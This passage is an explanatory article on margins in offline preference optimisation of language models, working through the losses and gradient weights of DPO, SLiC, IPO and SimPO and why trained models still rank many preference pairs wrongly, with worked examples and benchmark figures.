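# Margins in offline preference optimisation of language models, and how ranking accuracy limits it

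## Preference pairs, implicit rewards and ranking accuracy

Offline preference optimisation is a family of methods for fine-tuning language models on comparisons between answers. In each comparison, a person or another model has picked the better of two answers to the same prompt. Training then shifts probability towards the preferred answer and away from the other. "Offline" means that the comparisons come from a fixed dataset, so the model writes no new answers to be scored while it trains. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) proposed the best-known method, DPO, as a simpler alternative to reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Many later methods add a margin, an amount by which the preferred answer should beat the other, and recent ones set it separately for each pair.

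### Pairs and probabilities

Each data point is a preference pair, which consists of a prompt $x$ and two answers, $y_w$ labelled preferred and $y_l$ labelled rejected (the subscripts stand for "win" and "lose"). The label doesn't record how strong the preference was, so a pair on which nine in ten raters agreed looks the same as one on which six in ten did. Chen, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings*, point out that most datasets either use a single rater or release only the aggregated choice, so the split among raters is usually unavailable.

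A language model produces text one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of one. At each step it assigns a probability to every possible next token, given the prompt and everything written so far. The probability of a whole answer is the product of these step probabilities, and its logarithm is therefore a sum:

$$\log \pi(y\mid x)=\sum_{i=1}^{|y|}\log \pi(y_i\mid x,\,y_{<i})$$

Here $\pi$ is the policy, meaning the model under training treated as a probability distribution over answers, and $|y|$ is the number of tokens in the answer. If a three-token answer has step probabilities 0.5, 0.2 and 0.9, the product is 0.09 and the log-probability is about −2.41 nats (a nat is the unit of the natural logarithm). Running the model on the given text yields the probability of each token, so the model does not have to generate the answer. In the usual implementation, which *Q-Reflector*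 (2026) describes for its own DPO training, the sum covers all the answer's tokens, including the end marker, but not the prompt or any padding.

Every token adds a zero or negative term to an answer's total log-probability, so long answers tend to have lower totals than short ones, regardless of quality. This causes much of the difficulty in measuring ranking accuracy.

### From a reward model to DPO

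To learn from pairs, one needs an assumption about how preferences arise. Almost all of this work uses the Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952. It supposes that each answer has a hidden score, the reward $r(x,y)$, and that the chance of one answer winning depends only on the difference between the two scores:

$$p(y_1\succ y_2\mid x)=\sigma\big(r(x,y_1)-r(x,y_2)\big),\qquad \sigma(z)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

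Two answers with equal rewards each have a 50% chance of being preferred. A lead of 1 raises the higher-reward answer's chance to 73%, and a lead of 2 raises it to 88%. Adding the same constant to both rewards doesn't change these chances. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (Raheja and Pochhi, 2026) lists two standard ways human preferences can violate this model: they can run in a circle (A over B, B over C, C over A), and different annotators can want different things, which a single score per answer cannot express.

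RLHF uses the model in stages. Developers first fine-tune a language model on good demonstrations. They then collect preference pairs and fit a reward model, a network that outputs a score for an answer, by minimising $-\log\sigma(r(x,y_w)-r(x,y_l))$ over the pairs. Finally they train the policy to earn a high reward while staying close to a frozen copy of the starting model, the reference model $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$:

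$$\max_{\pi}\;\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\big[r(x,y)\big]-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\big)$$

The second term is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the average of $\log(\pi/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$ over answers sampled from the policy. The constant $\beta$ sets how strongly the objective penalises drift from the reference model. Without that penalty, the policy could move towards text on which the reward model is unreliable, or collapse onto a few high-scoring answers. Sampling text is a discrete operation, so one cannot differentiate the objective directly, which is why the last stage normally uses reinforcement learning, with the model generating answers throughout.

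DPO starts from the fact that this objective has an exact solution. For a given prompt, a little algebra turns it into $-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*)+\beta\log Z(x)$, where

$$\pi^*(y\mid x)=\frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\,\exp\!\big(r(x,y)/\beta\big)$$

A KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when the two distributions agree, so the best policy is $\pi^*$. This policy is the reference model with each answer's probability scaled up or down according to its reward. With $\beta=0.1$, for example, a reward lead of 0.5 multiplies the ratio of two answers' probabilities by $e^5$, about 148.

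The obstacle is $Z(x)$, the constant that makes the probabilities add up to one. It is a sum over every possible answer, which is far too expensive to estimate in practice. Rafailov and colleagues got round it by solving the equation for the reward instead:

$$r(x,y)=\beta\log\frac{\pi^*(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)}+\beta\log Z(x)$$

The awkward term depends on the prompt and not on the answer. Bradley–Terry uses only the difference between two rewards for the same prompt, so the term cancels. Putting the trainable policy $\pi_\theta$ in place of $\pi^*$ and maximising the likelihood of the observed labels gives the DPO loss:

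$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}}=-\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\log\sigma\big(\hat r_\theta(x,y_w)-\hat r_\theta(x,y_l)\big)\Big],\qquad \hat r_\theta=\beta\log(\pi_\theta/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$$

This has the same form as the reward-model loss, with the implicit reward $\hat r_\theta$ in place of the reward. The implicit reward measures how far training has raised or lowered an answer's log-probability. Training needs no separate reward model and no sampling. However, the equivalence with RLHF holds only at the optimum. Raheja and Pochhi stress that the KL constraint also holds only there, and nothing enforces it at the intermediate policies during training.

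### Policy, reference and relative margins

Regrouping the terms inside the loss makes it easier to see what DPO does to a single pair. Yuan, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Mismatch within Reference-based Preference Optimization*, give names to the parts:

$$\Delta_\theta=\log\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)-\log\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x),\qquad \Delta_{\mathrm{ref}}=\log\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w\mid x)-\log\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l\mid x)$$

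The policy margin $\Delta_\theta$ is the log-probability of the preferred answer minus that of the rejected answer, under the model being trained. The reference margin $\Delta_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is the same difference under the frozen copy. DPO trains the model to increase the relative margin, $\Delta_\theta-\Delta_{\mathrm{ref}}$, and the loss on each pair is $-\log\sigma(\beta(\Delta_\theta-\Delta_{\mathrm{ref}}))$.

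Suppose the reference model gives the preferred answer a log-probability of −53 and the rejected answer −50. The reference margin is −3, so this is a pessimistic pair, meaning that the model gave the rejected answer a higher probability before any preference training. The policy starts identical to the reference model, so the relative margin is 0 and the loss is $\log 2$, about 0.69. Training then raises the preferred answer's log-probability to −52 and lowers the rejected answer's to −51. The policy margin is now −1 and the relative margin is −1 − (−3) = +2.

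With $\beta=1$, the loss has dropped to 0.13, and the implicit rewards correspond to an 88% chance that the preferred answer wins. But the policy still gives the rejected answer about 2.7 times the probability of the preferred one, so the pair remains misranked. Yuan and colleagues use these same three margins to show that the DPO loss on a pair can be small while the policy still ranks the two answers in the wrong order.

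### Accuracy measures that disagree

Ranking accuracy is the share of pairs in which the policy gives the preferred answer the higher total probability, which means the policy margin is positive. Chen and colleagues also report a length-normalised version, which divides each answer's log-probability by its number of tokens before comparing. For a DPO model, reward accuracy is the share of pairs with a positive relative margin. The pair above counts as correct under reward accuracy but not under ranking accuracy.

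Length can make the measures differ much more. Suppose a preferred answer has 200 tokens with an average log-probability of −0.9 nats per token, a rejected answer has 100 tokens with an average of −1.0, and the reference model gave them total log-probabilities of −190 and −101.

| Measure | Preferred answer | Rejected answer | Order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ranking accuracy (total log-probability) | −180 | −100 | wrong |
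| Length-normalised ranking accuracy (per token) | −0.9 | −1.0 | right |
| Reward accuracy (change from the reference) | +10 | +1 | right |

The policy gives the preferred answer a higher average log-probability per token, but the answer's total is 80 nats lower because it is twice as long. For the preferred answer to have the higher total, its average would need to be above −0.5 nats per token, which means raising its typical token probability from about 0.41 to above 0.61. Reward accuracy also depends on the reference model's log-probabilities. If the reference totals had been −170 for the preferred answer and −95 for the other, the same policy would have a relative margin of −5 and would fail on that measure as well.

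A DPO-trained model's implicit reward and its average log-probability per token often rank a preference pair differently. Meng, Xia and Chen (2024), in *SimPO*, trained a model with DPO and looked at the training pairs that its implicit reward ordered correctly. In almost half of them, the rejected response had a higher average log-probability per token than the preferred one.

Researchers disagree about which version of ranking accuracy matters. Chen and colleagues doubt that the length-normalised version means much in practice, because nobody has a clear way to sample from a length-normalised likelihood. Meng and colleagues, whose method SimPO trains directly on the per-token average, reply in effect that this average approximates what guides generation, and they note that it is commonly used to rank candidates in beam search (a decoding procedure that keeps several partial answers at once).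 The objection from Chen and colleagues is literally correct, since plain sampling draws an answer with its total probability. But when two answers differ a lot in length, their total probabilities mostly reflect that difference, so a "wrong" order is weak evidence that the model has failed to learn the preference.

Papers also use these terms differently, so a reported gain in "accuracy" is hard to interpret without knowing which score was used to compute it. Meng and colleagues compute reward accuracy with each method's own reward, so the figure for SimPO is a length-normalised ranking accuracy, while the figure for DPO depends on the reference model. In *AMaPO*, Deng, Feng and Lei (2025) define ranking accuracy by total probability but use the sign of a method's own score in their analysis, arguing that the two agree for most methods. They can disagree when the score is divided by length,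 as the 200-token example shows.

### Datasets and benchmarks

Many of these experiments use the training set *UltraFeedback* (Cui, Yuan and colleagues, 2023), which has 63,967 prompts. Four models from a pool of 17 answered each prompt, and GPT-4 scored every answer from 1 to 5 on instruction-following, truthfulness, honesty and helpfulness. Experimenters often keep only the prompts. For example, Meng and colleagues трained their instruction-tuned models on new answers: the starting model wrote five per prompt, and they took the best and worst according to PairRM, an automatic scorer.

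HelpSteer is a series of human-annotated datasets from NVIDIA. The latest, *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025), contains 40,476 comparisons. Three to five annotators rated each one on a scale from −3 (the first answer is much better) to +3 (the second is much better). These ratings record the strength of a preference, which is lost if the data only show which answer was preferred.

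The remaining benchmarks test trained models. AlpacaEval 2 and MT-Bench score what a model writes. AlpacaEval 2 has 805 instructions. GPT-4 Turbo writes the competing answers and also acts as the judge, and the win rate is the judge's average probability of picking the tested model's answer. Judges of this kind tend to pick longer answers. In *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024) found that one GPT-4 model's win rate was 22.9% when it was asked to be concise and 64.3% when it was asked to be detailed. Their length-controlled win rate fits a regression to the judge's verdicts, with terms for the model, the difference in length and the difficulty of the instruction, and then sets the length term to zero. This narrowed the same model's range to between 41.9% and 51.6%.

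*Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) introduced MT-Bench, a set of 80 multi-turn questions in eight categories. In the preference optimisation experiments, a GPT-4 judge grades the answers from 1 to 10. Meng and colleagues found that MT-Bench barely separates one training method from another.

*RM-Bench* (Liu, Yao and colleagues, 2024) tests reward models on given answers. It has about 1,330 prompts in chat, code, mathematics and safety, each with a good and a bad answer that may differ only slightly. In one example, the bad answer explains Schrödinger's cat with "entanglement" where the good one uses "superposition". A reward model scored the two at 4.47 and 4.48, and gave 4.66 to a longer version of the bad answer.

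Each answer in RM-Bench comes in three styles (concise, detailed, and detailed with formatting), which makes nine comparisons per prompt. *AdaJudge* (2026) describes the Easy split as comparisons in which the preferred answer has the more elaborate style, Normal as those in which the styles match, and Hard as those in which the preferred answer has the simpler style. A scorer that always picked the more elaborate answer would get 100% on Easy and 0% on Hard. A scorer that used total log-probability should tend to favour the simpler style, since the concise chat answers average 40 tokens and the detailed ones more than 350. Liu and colleagues score DPO models by the implicit reward when the reference model is available and by the policy's log-probability alone when it is not, so a DPO model's RM-Bench accuracy can be based on either score.

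### The question about margins

A target margin is an amount that the loss subtracts from the gap between two answers' scores, which changes how strongly each pair influences training. One question is whether such a margin can correct the order of misranked pairs. There are many to correct, since most of the preference-tuned models that Chen and colleagues measured ranked fewer than 60% of pairs correctly on common datasets. Correcting them may not produce a better model, because a policy might learn to tell two given answers apart without writing better ones of its own. Chen and colleagues also decline to treat ranking accuracy as a measure of quality.

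## How a margin changes what the model learns from a pair

Most margin methods share one loss and differ in what they put into it. For a single preference pair the loss is

$$\mathcal{L}=-\log\sigma(s-\gamma)$$

where $s$ is the score gap (the preferred answer's score minus the rejected answer's) and $\gamma$ is the target margin. Deng and colleagues use a version of this form to compare methods, as do Sun, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Preference Optimization via Dynamic Target Margins*.

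With $\gamma=0$ this is the ordinary Bradley–Terry loss. A positive $\gamma$ changes the underlying assumption, so that the preferred answer has an even chance of winning only when its score is ahead by $\gamma$. Meng and colleagues note that this term is known in Bradley–Terry models as home advantage. The preferred answer is like the visiting team, which must be better than its hosts by $\gamma$ to have an even chance.

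### The gradient weight

Training moves the model's parameters $\theta$ in the direction that lowers the loss, so the effect of $\gamma$ shows up in the gradient. The derivative of $-\log\sigma(u)$ is $-(1-\sigma(u))$, which equals $-\sigma(-u)$. Substituting $u=s-\gamma$ and applying the chain rule gives

$$\nabla_\theta\mathcal{L}=-\,\sigma(\gamma-s)\,\nabla_\theta s$$

The last factor, $\nabla_\theta s$, is the direction that widens the score gap. The factor in front of it, $\sigma(\gamma-s)$, is the gradient weight. If $\gamma$ doesn't depend on $\theta$, it appears only in the weight, so a target margin changes how strongly a pair moves the model but not in which direction.

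| Score gap $s$ | Weight with $\gamma=0$ | Weight with $\gamma=2$ | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| −3 | 0.95 | 0.99 | 0.04 |
| −1 | 0.73 | 0.95 | 0.22 |
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.88 | 0.38 |
| 1 | 0.27 | 0.73 | 0.46 |
| 3 | 0.05 | 0.27 | 0.22 |

Raising the target from 0 to 2 shifts the curve two units to the right. The weight drops to 0.1 at a gap of 2.2 without a target and at 4.2 with a target of 2, so the pair keeps a useful gradient for longer. The pair still contributes to the gradient after the gap reaches the target, because the weight is exactly 0.5 at $s=\gamma$ and approaches zero only as the gap grows further.

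The weight also can't exceed 1, however large the target. A pair with a gap of −3 already has a weight of 0.95 without a target, so a target can add at most 0.05. A constant positive target increases the weight most at $s=\gamma/2$, where the policy already ranks the pair correctly. Among misranked pairs, it adds least to those with the most negative gaps, which is a drawback if the margin is meant to correct them.

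The relative weights of the pairs matter more than their absolute size, because common optimisers such as Adam, which Meng and colleagues used, rescale each update by the recent size of the gradients. This largely cancels out a uniform increase in all the weights. Without a target, the pair at −3 has 20 times the weight of the pair at +3, but a target of 2 reduces that ratio to 3.7.

### DPO's target comes from the reference model

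DPO has no explicit margin, but its loss on a pair, $-\log\sigma(\beta\Delta_\theta-\beta\Delta_{\mathrm{ref}})$, has the common form, with $\beta\Delta_\theta$ as the score gap and $\beta\Delta_{\mathrm{ref}}$ in place of $\gamma$. The reference model fixes this margin for each pair before training begins, and Deng and colleagues stress that it need not be positive.

The earlier pair has a reference margin of −3, which is DPO's target for it. The policy starts at that margin, so the pair's weight is 0.5. With $\beta=1$, the weight drops to $\sigma(-2)$, about 0.12, by the time the policy margin has risen to −1, although the pair is still misranked. With a target of zero, the weight at that margin would be 0.73. Every pair has a weight of 0.5 at the first step of DPO, even one with a reference margin of +3, which the policy already ranks correctly by a wide margin.

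Part of a negative target is useful because it corrects for length. In the 200-token example above, the reference margin was −89, mostly because of the difference in length. With $\beta=0.1$, DPO's target for that pair is −8.9, which offsets most of the length disadvantage. Meng and colleagues measured this effect using the rank correlation between an answer's length and its average log-probability per token, on answers kept out of training. The correlation was 0.82 for a model trained on total log-probabilities with no reference model, 0.59 for DPO and 0.34 for SimPO, which scores answers per token.

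DPO's target also changes sign when the two labels are swapped, because it is the difference between the reference model's scores for the two answers. A constant margin keeps its sign and always counts against whichever answer is labelled "preferred". Gaikwad (2025), in *When Are Two RLHF Objectives the Same?*, tries to reduce 33 training methods to a few basic operations to find out which are the same objective under different names. In that scheme, DPO's reference term is an adjustment to each answer's score. A constant margin has to be part of the loss function instead, because a constant added to both scores would cancel when one is subtracted from the other. Gaikwad's formula for SimPO leaves the constant out.

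DPO's reference model already sets a target margin for each pair, but one can still add a constant to it. Meng and colleagues tried this on two models. The length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2 went from 15.1% to 15.2% on one and fell from 26.8% to 23.0% on the other. They suspect that the reference model's target already serves the same purpose as the constant, which would explain the negligible change better than the drop.

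### SLiC and the hinge loss

The earliest of the fixed-target methods has a simpler loss. Zhao, Joshi and colleagues (2023), in *SLiC-HF*, adapted a technique called sequence likelihood calibration to human preferences:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{SLiC}}=\max\big(0,\;\delta-\Delta_\theta\big)-\lambda\log\pi_\theta(y_{\mathrm{ref}}\mid x)$$

The first term is a hinge loss, as used in support vector machines. Here $\delta$ is the target margin, and the score gap is the policy margin, with no reference model. The second term is ordinary fine-tuning on a good answer $y_{\mathrm{ref}}$, which keeps the policy near its starting point.

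While the policy margin $\Delta_\theta$ is below $\delta$, the hinge equals $\delta-\Delta_\theta$ and its gradient is $-\nabla_\theta\Delta_\theta$, so the pair's weight is 1. Above $\delta$, the hinge is flat and the weight is 0. A pair that falls short of $\delta$ by 0.1 nats therefore gets the same weight as one that falls short by 80, and a pair that has passed $\delta$ gets no weight unless later updates pull its margin back below $\delta$.

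Zhao and colleagues set the target $\delta$ to 1.0, so the preferred answer should be about 2.7 times as probable as the other. They trained a 770-million-parameter model to summarise Reddit posts, using 64,000 human comparisons. A ranking model ranked its summaries above the human-written ones 83% of the time, up from 45% before preference training. The average summary also grew from 24 words to 41. These results show that a fixed-target loss can work without reinforcement learning, but Zhao and colleagues report no runs with other values of $\delta$, so we can't tell how much of the gain came from the margin.

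### IPO and near-certain labels

IPO, or identity preference optimisation, has a finite target to avoid a weakness in the Bradley–Terry model, described in *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences* (Azar, Rowland and colleagues, 2024). The Bradley–Terry model converts a probability of winning into a reward difference through the log-odds, $\log\frac{p}{1-p}$, which has no upper limit. A rise in the probability from 99% to 99.9% adds as much reward as a rise from 50% to 91%. If one answer always wins, the reward difference is infinite, and the optimal policy gives the other answer a probability of zero, however strongly $\beta$ penalises leaving the reference model.

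Real preferences are rarely certain, but the data can make them look certain. If 80% of people prefer one answer and a dataset records a single vote, the observed frequency will be 0% or 100%. The DPO loss on that pair keeps falling as the gap grows, so the objective always favours a larger gap. Azar and colleagues argue that ordinary RLHF avoids this because its reward model underfits, so the rewards stay finite even when the best fit to the labels would be infinite. DPO has no separate reward model and so lacks this protection.

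Their remedy is to replace the log-odds with the probability of winning itself, which cannot exceed 1. The policy maximises its chance of beating answers from a fixed distribution, minus the usual KL penalty. To turn this into a loss on pairs, they count each comparison twice, once in each order. Let $h=\Delta_\theta-\Delta_{\mathrm{ref}}$ be the relative margin. In the recorded order its target is $1/\beta$, and in the reverse order the target is 0. Averaging the two squared errors gives

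$$\tfrac12\Big[\big(h-\tfrac1\beta\big)^2+h^2\Big]=\Big(h-\tfrac{1}{2\beta}\Big)^2+\text{constant}$$

so the target is halfway between them, at $1/(2\beta)$. With $\beta=0.1$ that is 5 nats. Azar and colleagues multiply the loss by $\beta$, which makes the gradient weight $1-2\beta h$. This weight is 1 at the start of training and falls in a straight line to 0 at the target. Past the target it is negative, so training pulls the gap back. Neither DPO nor SLiC does this. *Human Alignment of Large Language Models through Online Preference Optimisation* (2024) makes the same contrast: the square discourages the policy's log-ratios from moving far from the reference model's, while the minimiser of the DPO loss has no such property.

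Suppose there are only two possible answers, the reference model gives each a probability of 50%, and the first is always preferred. DPO drives the first answer's probability to 100% whatever the value of $\beta$. Under IPO it settles at $\sigma(1/(2\beta))$, which is 51% for $\beta=10$, 62% for $\beta=1$ and 99% for $\beta=0.1$. Azar and colleagues confirmed the pattern by training small policies over three answers for 18,000 steps. DPO put all the probability on the winner at every $\beta$ they tried. Unlike in these toy problems, a language model is trained on each pair only once or a few times and shares its parameters across all pairs, so in practice training ends long before any gap becomes infinite.

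IPO's target is added to the reference margin, so a pair that meets it has a policy margin of $\Delta_{\mathrm{ref}}+1/(2\beta)$. Chen and colleagues observe that every pair can end up in the right order only if $1/(2\beta)$ is larger than the magnitude of the most negative reference margin in the dataset. A reference margin of −3 requires $\beta$ below about 0.17. The 200-token example, with a reference margin of −89, requires $\beta$ below 0.006, which makes the penalty for moving away from the reference model very weak.

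It is less clear how much the shape of the loss matters in practice. Tang, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Generalized Preference Optimization*, put the logistic, hinge and squared losses into one family, each applied to the relative margin. They agree that the logistic loss keeps pushing this margin towards infinity and that the other two curb this. But in a controlled experiment and a summarisation task, the variants performed about equally well once each had a suitable $\beta$. Meng and colleagues found a larger difference in chat models: IPO's length-controlled win rate was 3 to 7 points below DPO's in all four settings. In one setting, the difference shrank to 1.4 points when a stronger reward model picked the preferred answers. Neither study supports the idea that a finite target helps by itself.

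### SimPO's constant target

SimPO combines the logistic loss with a constant target and a score that divides by length:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{SimPO}}=-\log\sigma\big(\beta\,(a_w-a_l)-\gamma\big)$$

Here $a_w$ and $a_l$ are the average log-probabilities per token of the preferred and rejected answers, so the score gap is $\beta$ times the difference between them. There is no reference model, so the target is the same for every pair.

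Suppose $\beta=2$ and $\gamma=1$, and the preferred answer is ahead by 0.2 nats per token. The score gap is 0.4 and the gradient weight is $\sigma(1-0.4)$, about 0.65. Without the margin, the weight would be $\sigma(-0.4)$, about 0.40. The score gap equals the margin when the lead reaches $\gamma/\beta=0.5$ nats per token. The preferred answer's typical token is then 1.65 times as probable as the other's. If both answers have 200 tokens, this lead amounts to 100 nats of total log-probability, compared with 1 nat in SLiC.

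*The Alignment Paradox* (2026), which links preference training to confident false statements, derives the same gradient for individual tokens. Each token of the preferred answer gets a push proportional to the pair's weight times one minus the token's current probability. The paper argues that this push continues after the pair is in the right order, whether or not the text is true. It describes the push as lasting until the lead reaches $\gamma/\beta$, but half the weight remains at that point, so the push lasts longer.

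The four methods compare as follows.

| Method | Score gap $s$ | Target | Gradient weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | $\beta\Delta_\theta$ | $\beta\Delta_{\mathrm{ref}}$, differs by pair | $\sigma(\text{target}-s)$ |
| SLiC | $\Delta_\theta$ | $\delta$ | 1 below the target, 0 above it |
| IPO | $\Delta_\theta-\Delta_{\mathrm{ref}}$ | $1/(2\beta)$ | $1-2\beta s$, negative above the target |
| SimPO | $\beta$ × per-token difference | $\gamma$ | $\sigma(\gamma-s)$ |

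Meng and colleagues tested SimPO in 2024 on two model families, Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B. In the "Base" settings, they fine-tuned a raw model themselves and then trained it on UltraFeedback. In the "Instruct" settings, they started with the developers' own chat models. The table gives length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2 and each tuned model's target in nats per token. They ran SimPO without its margin only on the Mistral models.

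| Setting | DPO | SimPO, $\gamma=0$ | SimPO, tuned $\gamma$ | Tuned $\gamma/\beta$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-Base | 15.1% | 16.8% | 21.5% | 0.80 |
| Mistral-Instruct | 26.8% | 30.9% | 32.1% | 0.12 |
| Llama-3-Base | 18.2% | – | 22.0% | 0.50 |
| Llama-3-Instruct | 40.3% | – | 44.7% | 0.56 |

SimPO beat DPO by 3.8 to 6.4 points, and it also led on Arena-Hard, a set of 500 mostly technical prompts. But the two methods differ in their scores as well as their targets, and the runs with $\gamma=0$ separate the two effects. Adding the margin raised the win rate by 4.7 points on Mistral-Base and 1.2 on Mistral-Instruct. The 1.2-point gain is no larger than the standard deviation of the benchmark's raw win rate in these runs, about 1.3 points. Removing the division by length had a much larger effect, lowering the win rate by 9.6 and 13.0 points respectively.

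The comparison also gave SimPO more chances to find a good setting, because the search covered twelve combinations of $\beta$ and $\gamma$ for SimPO but only three values of $\beta$ for DPO. Later tests under common conditions are a better guide to how the methods rank.

### What happened as the target grew

Meng and colleagues also varied the target margin $\gamma$ while holding the rest of the method fixed. As $\gamma$ grew, length-normalised ranking accuracy on held-out pairs rose, while the win rate on AlpacaEval 2 rose at first and then fell. Past some point, then, increasing $\gamma$ improved the model's ranking of given answers but made the answers it wrote worse.

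A likely reason is that the loss depends only on the gap between the two answers' average log-probabilities. As $\gamma$ grew, the average log-probability of the preferred answers went down. Say a preferred answer starts at −0.9 nats per token and the rejected one at −1.0. If training moves them to −1.1 and −1.7, the gap grows from 0.1 to 0.6 and passes a target of 0.5, but the probability of a typical token in the preferred answer falls from 0.41 to 0.33. The lost probability goes to other text, and no term in the loss depends on the quality of that text. Meng and colleagues suggest a trade-off between fitting the preferences and keeping the likelihoods well calibrated, but they did not test this explanation.

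SLiC's fine-tuning term offers one protection by directly raising the log-probability of a good answer. When Meng and colleagues added a similar term to SimPO on Llama-3-Instruct, accuracy on GSM8K, which tests school mathematics, recovered from 56% to 64% (it was 69% before preference training), but the length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval fell from 53.7% to 41.4%. This suggests that maintaining the likelihood of preferred answers protects some skills but loses much of what AlpacaEval's judge rewards.

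### Pairs of unequal difficulty

The best constant target varied nearly sevenfold across models of similar size, from 0.12 to 0.80 nats per token in the table above. Meng and colleagues list the need to tune $\gamma$ by hand among SimPO's limitations and suggest finding its value automatically. Even a better constant would set the same target for every pair in a dataset, although the pairs differ.

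Sun and colleagues give an example of two preference pairs for a prompt about relieving stress from work. In the first, the preferred answer recommends outdoor sports at the weekend (reward score 0.9) and the rejected one recommends stretching during breaks (0.8). In the second, the preferred answer suggests sharing worries with friends or family (0.8) and the rejected one advises drinking more alcohol (0.1). SimPO sets the same target margin for both pairs. With $\gamma/\beta=0.5$ and answers of 100 tokens, meeting it would make the log-probability of the stretching advice 50 nats lower than that of the sports advice, although the two are almost equally good.

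Such cases may be common. When Sun and colleagues plotted SimPO's score gaps for a Mistral model on UltraFeedback, most pairs lay close to zero. With $\gamma=1$, a pair at zero has a weight of 0.73 instead of 0.50. The margin therefore increases the influence of a large group of pairs, including many in which neither response is clearly better.

Deng and colleagues object to a constant target margin for a different reason. If the policy already ranks a pair correctly but by less than the target, the pair still gets a strong update, which they consider wasteful and a cause of overfitting. They propose making the target depend on whether the policy currently ranks the pair correctly.

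Sun and colleagues would lower the target where the score gap is small, since the label is least trustworthy there, while Deng and colleagues would raise it for misranked pairs, since the policy has the most left to learn from them. The two proposals conflict when the gap is just below zero. Such a pair may be a hard one with a correct label or an easy one with a wrong label. The policy's own scores can't distinguish these cases, but information from outside the policy might. *Preference Tuning with Human Feedback on Language, Speech, and Vision Tasks* (2024) notes that even SLiC's $\delta$ can vary with how far apart the two answers are in score or rank.

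## Why DPO-trained models still rank pairs wrongly

In 2024 Chen and colleagues found that DPO-trained models rarely put most pairs in the right order, even though DPO raises the preferred answer's log-probability relative to the rejected answer's. Later papers offered different explanations, and a target margin can help with only some of the causes they identify.

### Accuracy of open models

Chen and colleagues tested 16 open models on 1,000 examples sampled from each of six preference datasets, comparing the probabilities each model gave to the competing answers. Most of the preference-tuned models scored below 60%, while guessing would give 50% on a dataset of pairs. The baseline is lower for UltraFeedback, where a model scored a point only if it put all four answers in the right order. Guessing would do that about 4% of the time.

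The problem starts before preference training. Reference models also had low ranking accuracy on every dataset except one synthetic set, and fine-tuning them on the preferred answers barely helped. That is unsurprising, since such training doesn't compare good answers with worse ones. Yuan and colleagues likewise found that adding a fine-tuning term on the preferred answer to DPO raised ranking accuracy only from 55.9% to 56.3%. DPO therefore usually starts with a large share of pairs in the wrong order, and its final accuracy depends on how many of them it corrects.

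### What perfect training would achieve

Even a perfectly trained DPO model would misrank some pairs, because the objective also keeps it close to the reference model. Chen and colleagues worked out how many. Let $\alpha$ be the share of raters who prefer $y_w$, and let $h=\Delta_\theta-\Delta_{\mathrm{ref}}$ be the relative margin. If training used unlimited labels from these raters, a share $\alpha$ of the labels would favour $y_w$ and the rest would favour $y_l$. The average loss on the pair would be

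$$-\alpha\log\sigma(\beta h)-(1-\alpha)\log\sigma(-\beta h)$$

Setting the derivative to zero gives $\sigma(\beta h)=\alpha$, so the loss is lowest when the implicit rewards reproduce the split among raters. Solving for the policy margin at this optimum gives

$$\Delta^*=\Delta_{\mathrm{ref}}+\frac1\beta\log\frac{\alpha}{1-\alpha}$$

RLHF has the same optimum because, under the Bradley–Terry model, the log-odds $\log\frac{\alpha}{1-\alpha}$ equal the difference in reward, and the RLHF solution adds that difference, divided by $\beta$, to the reference margin. The idealised ranking accuracy is the share of pairs for which $\Delta^*$ is positive.

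Suppose $\beta=0.1$ and the reference model favours the rejected answer by 20 nats. If 80% of raters prefer the other answer, the log-odds are 1.39 and the optimum raises the margin by 13.9 nats, to −6.1, so the pair stays misranked however long training runs. If 90% prefer it, the margin rises by 22.0 nats, to +2.0. In general, when the reference model favours the rejected answer by $c$ nats and a share $\alpha$ of raters prefer the other answer, the optimum ranks the pair correctly only if $\alpha>\sigma(\beta c)$. That threshold is 88% in this example, but it would be 55% with $\beta=0.01$, because a smaller $\beta$ lets the policy move further from the reference model.

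This calculation requires knowing how raters split on each pair, so Chen and colleagues used the validation set of AlpacaFarm, a collection of instructions for which several people judged each pair of responses. They computed the idealised accuracy for a range of $\beta$ values, and the table gives the medians.

| Model | Per-token accuracy | Idealised | Total-probability accuracy | Idealised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
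| Zephyr-7B-DPO | 54% | 98% | 42% | 99% |
| Tulu-2-DPO-7B | 53% | 97% | 42% | 99% |
| Gemma-7B-IT | 54% | 73% | 40% | 93% |
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | 53% | 97% | 40% | 99% |

The shortfall in ranking accuracy ranges from 19 to 59 percentage points. Preferred answers are usually longer, which lowers their total probability and probably explains why accuracy falls below 50% without length normalisation. Dividing each answer's log-probability by its length removes most of this disadvantage, but the models still rank pairs little better than chance.

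The idealised figures are probably too high, though. The formula gives an infinite margin when every rater agrees, so Chen and colleagues replaced 100% agreement with a slightly lower number. But a few raters can all agree on a pair that would divide a larger group. If 80% of people prefer an answer, four raters chosen at random will all prefer it 41% of the time. The formula then treats that 80% preference as nearly unanimous and predicts that training will correct the model's ranking of the pair.

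The comparison also doesn't separate failure to fit the training pairs from failure to generalise to new ones. The idealised figure assumes perfect training on the pairs in AlpacaFarm's validation set, but the four models had probably not trained on them. A model could fit its own training pairs perfectly and still score badly on this set. Separating the two failures requires looking at the pairs a model did train on.

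### Few pairs change order during training

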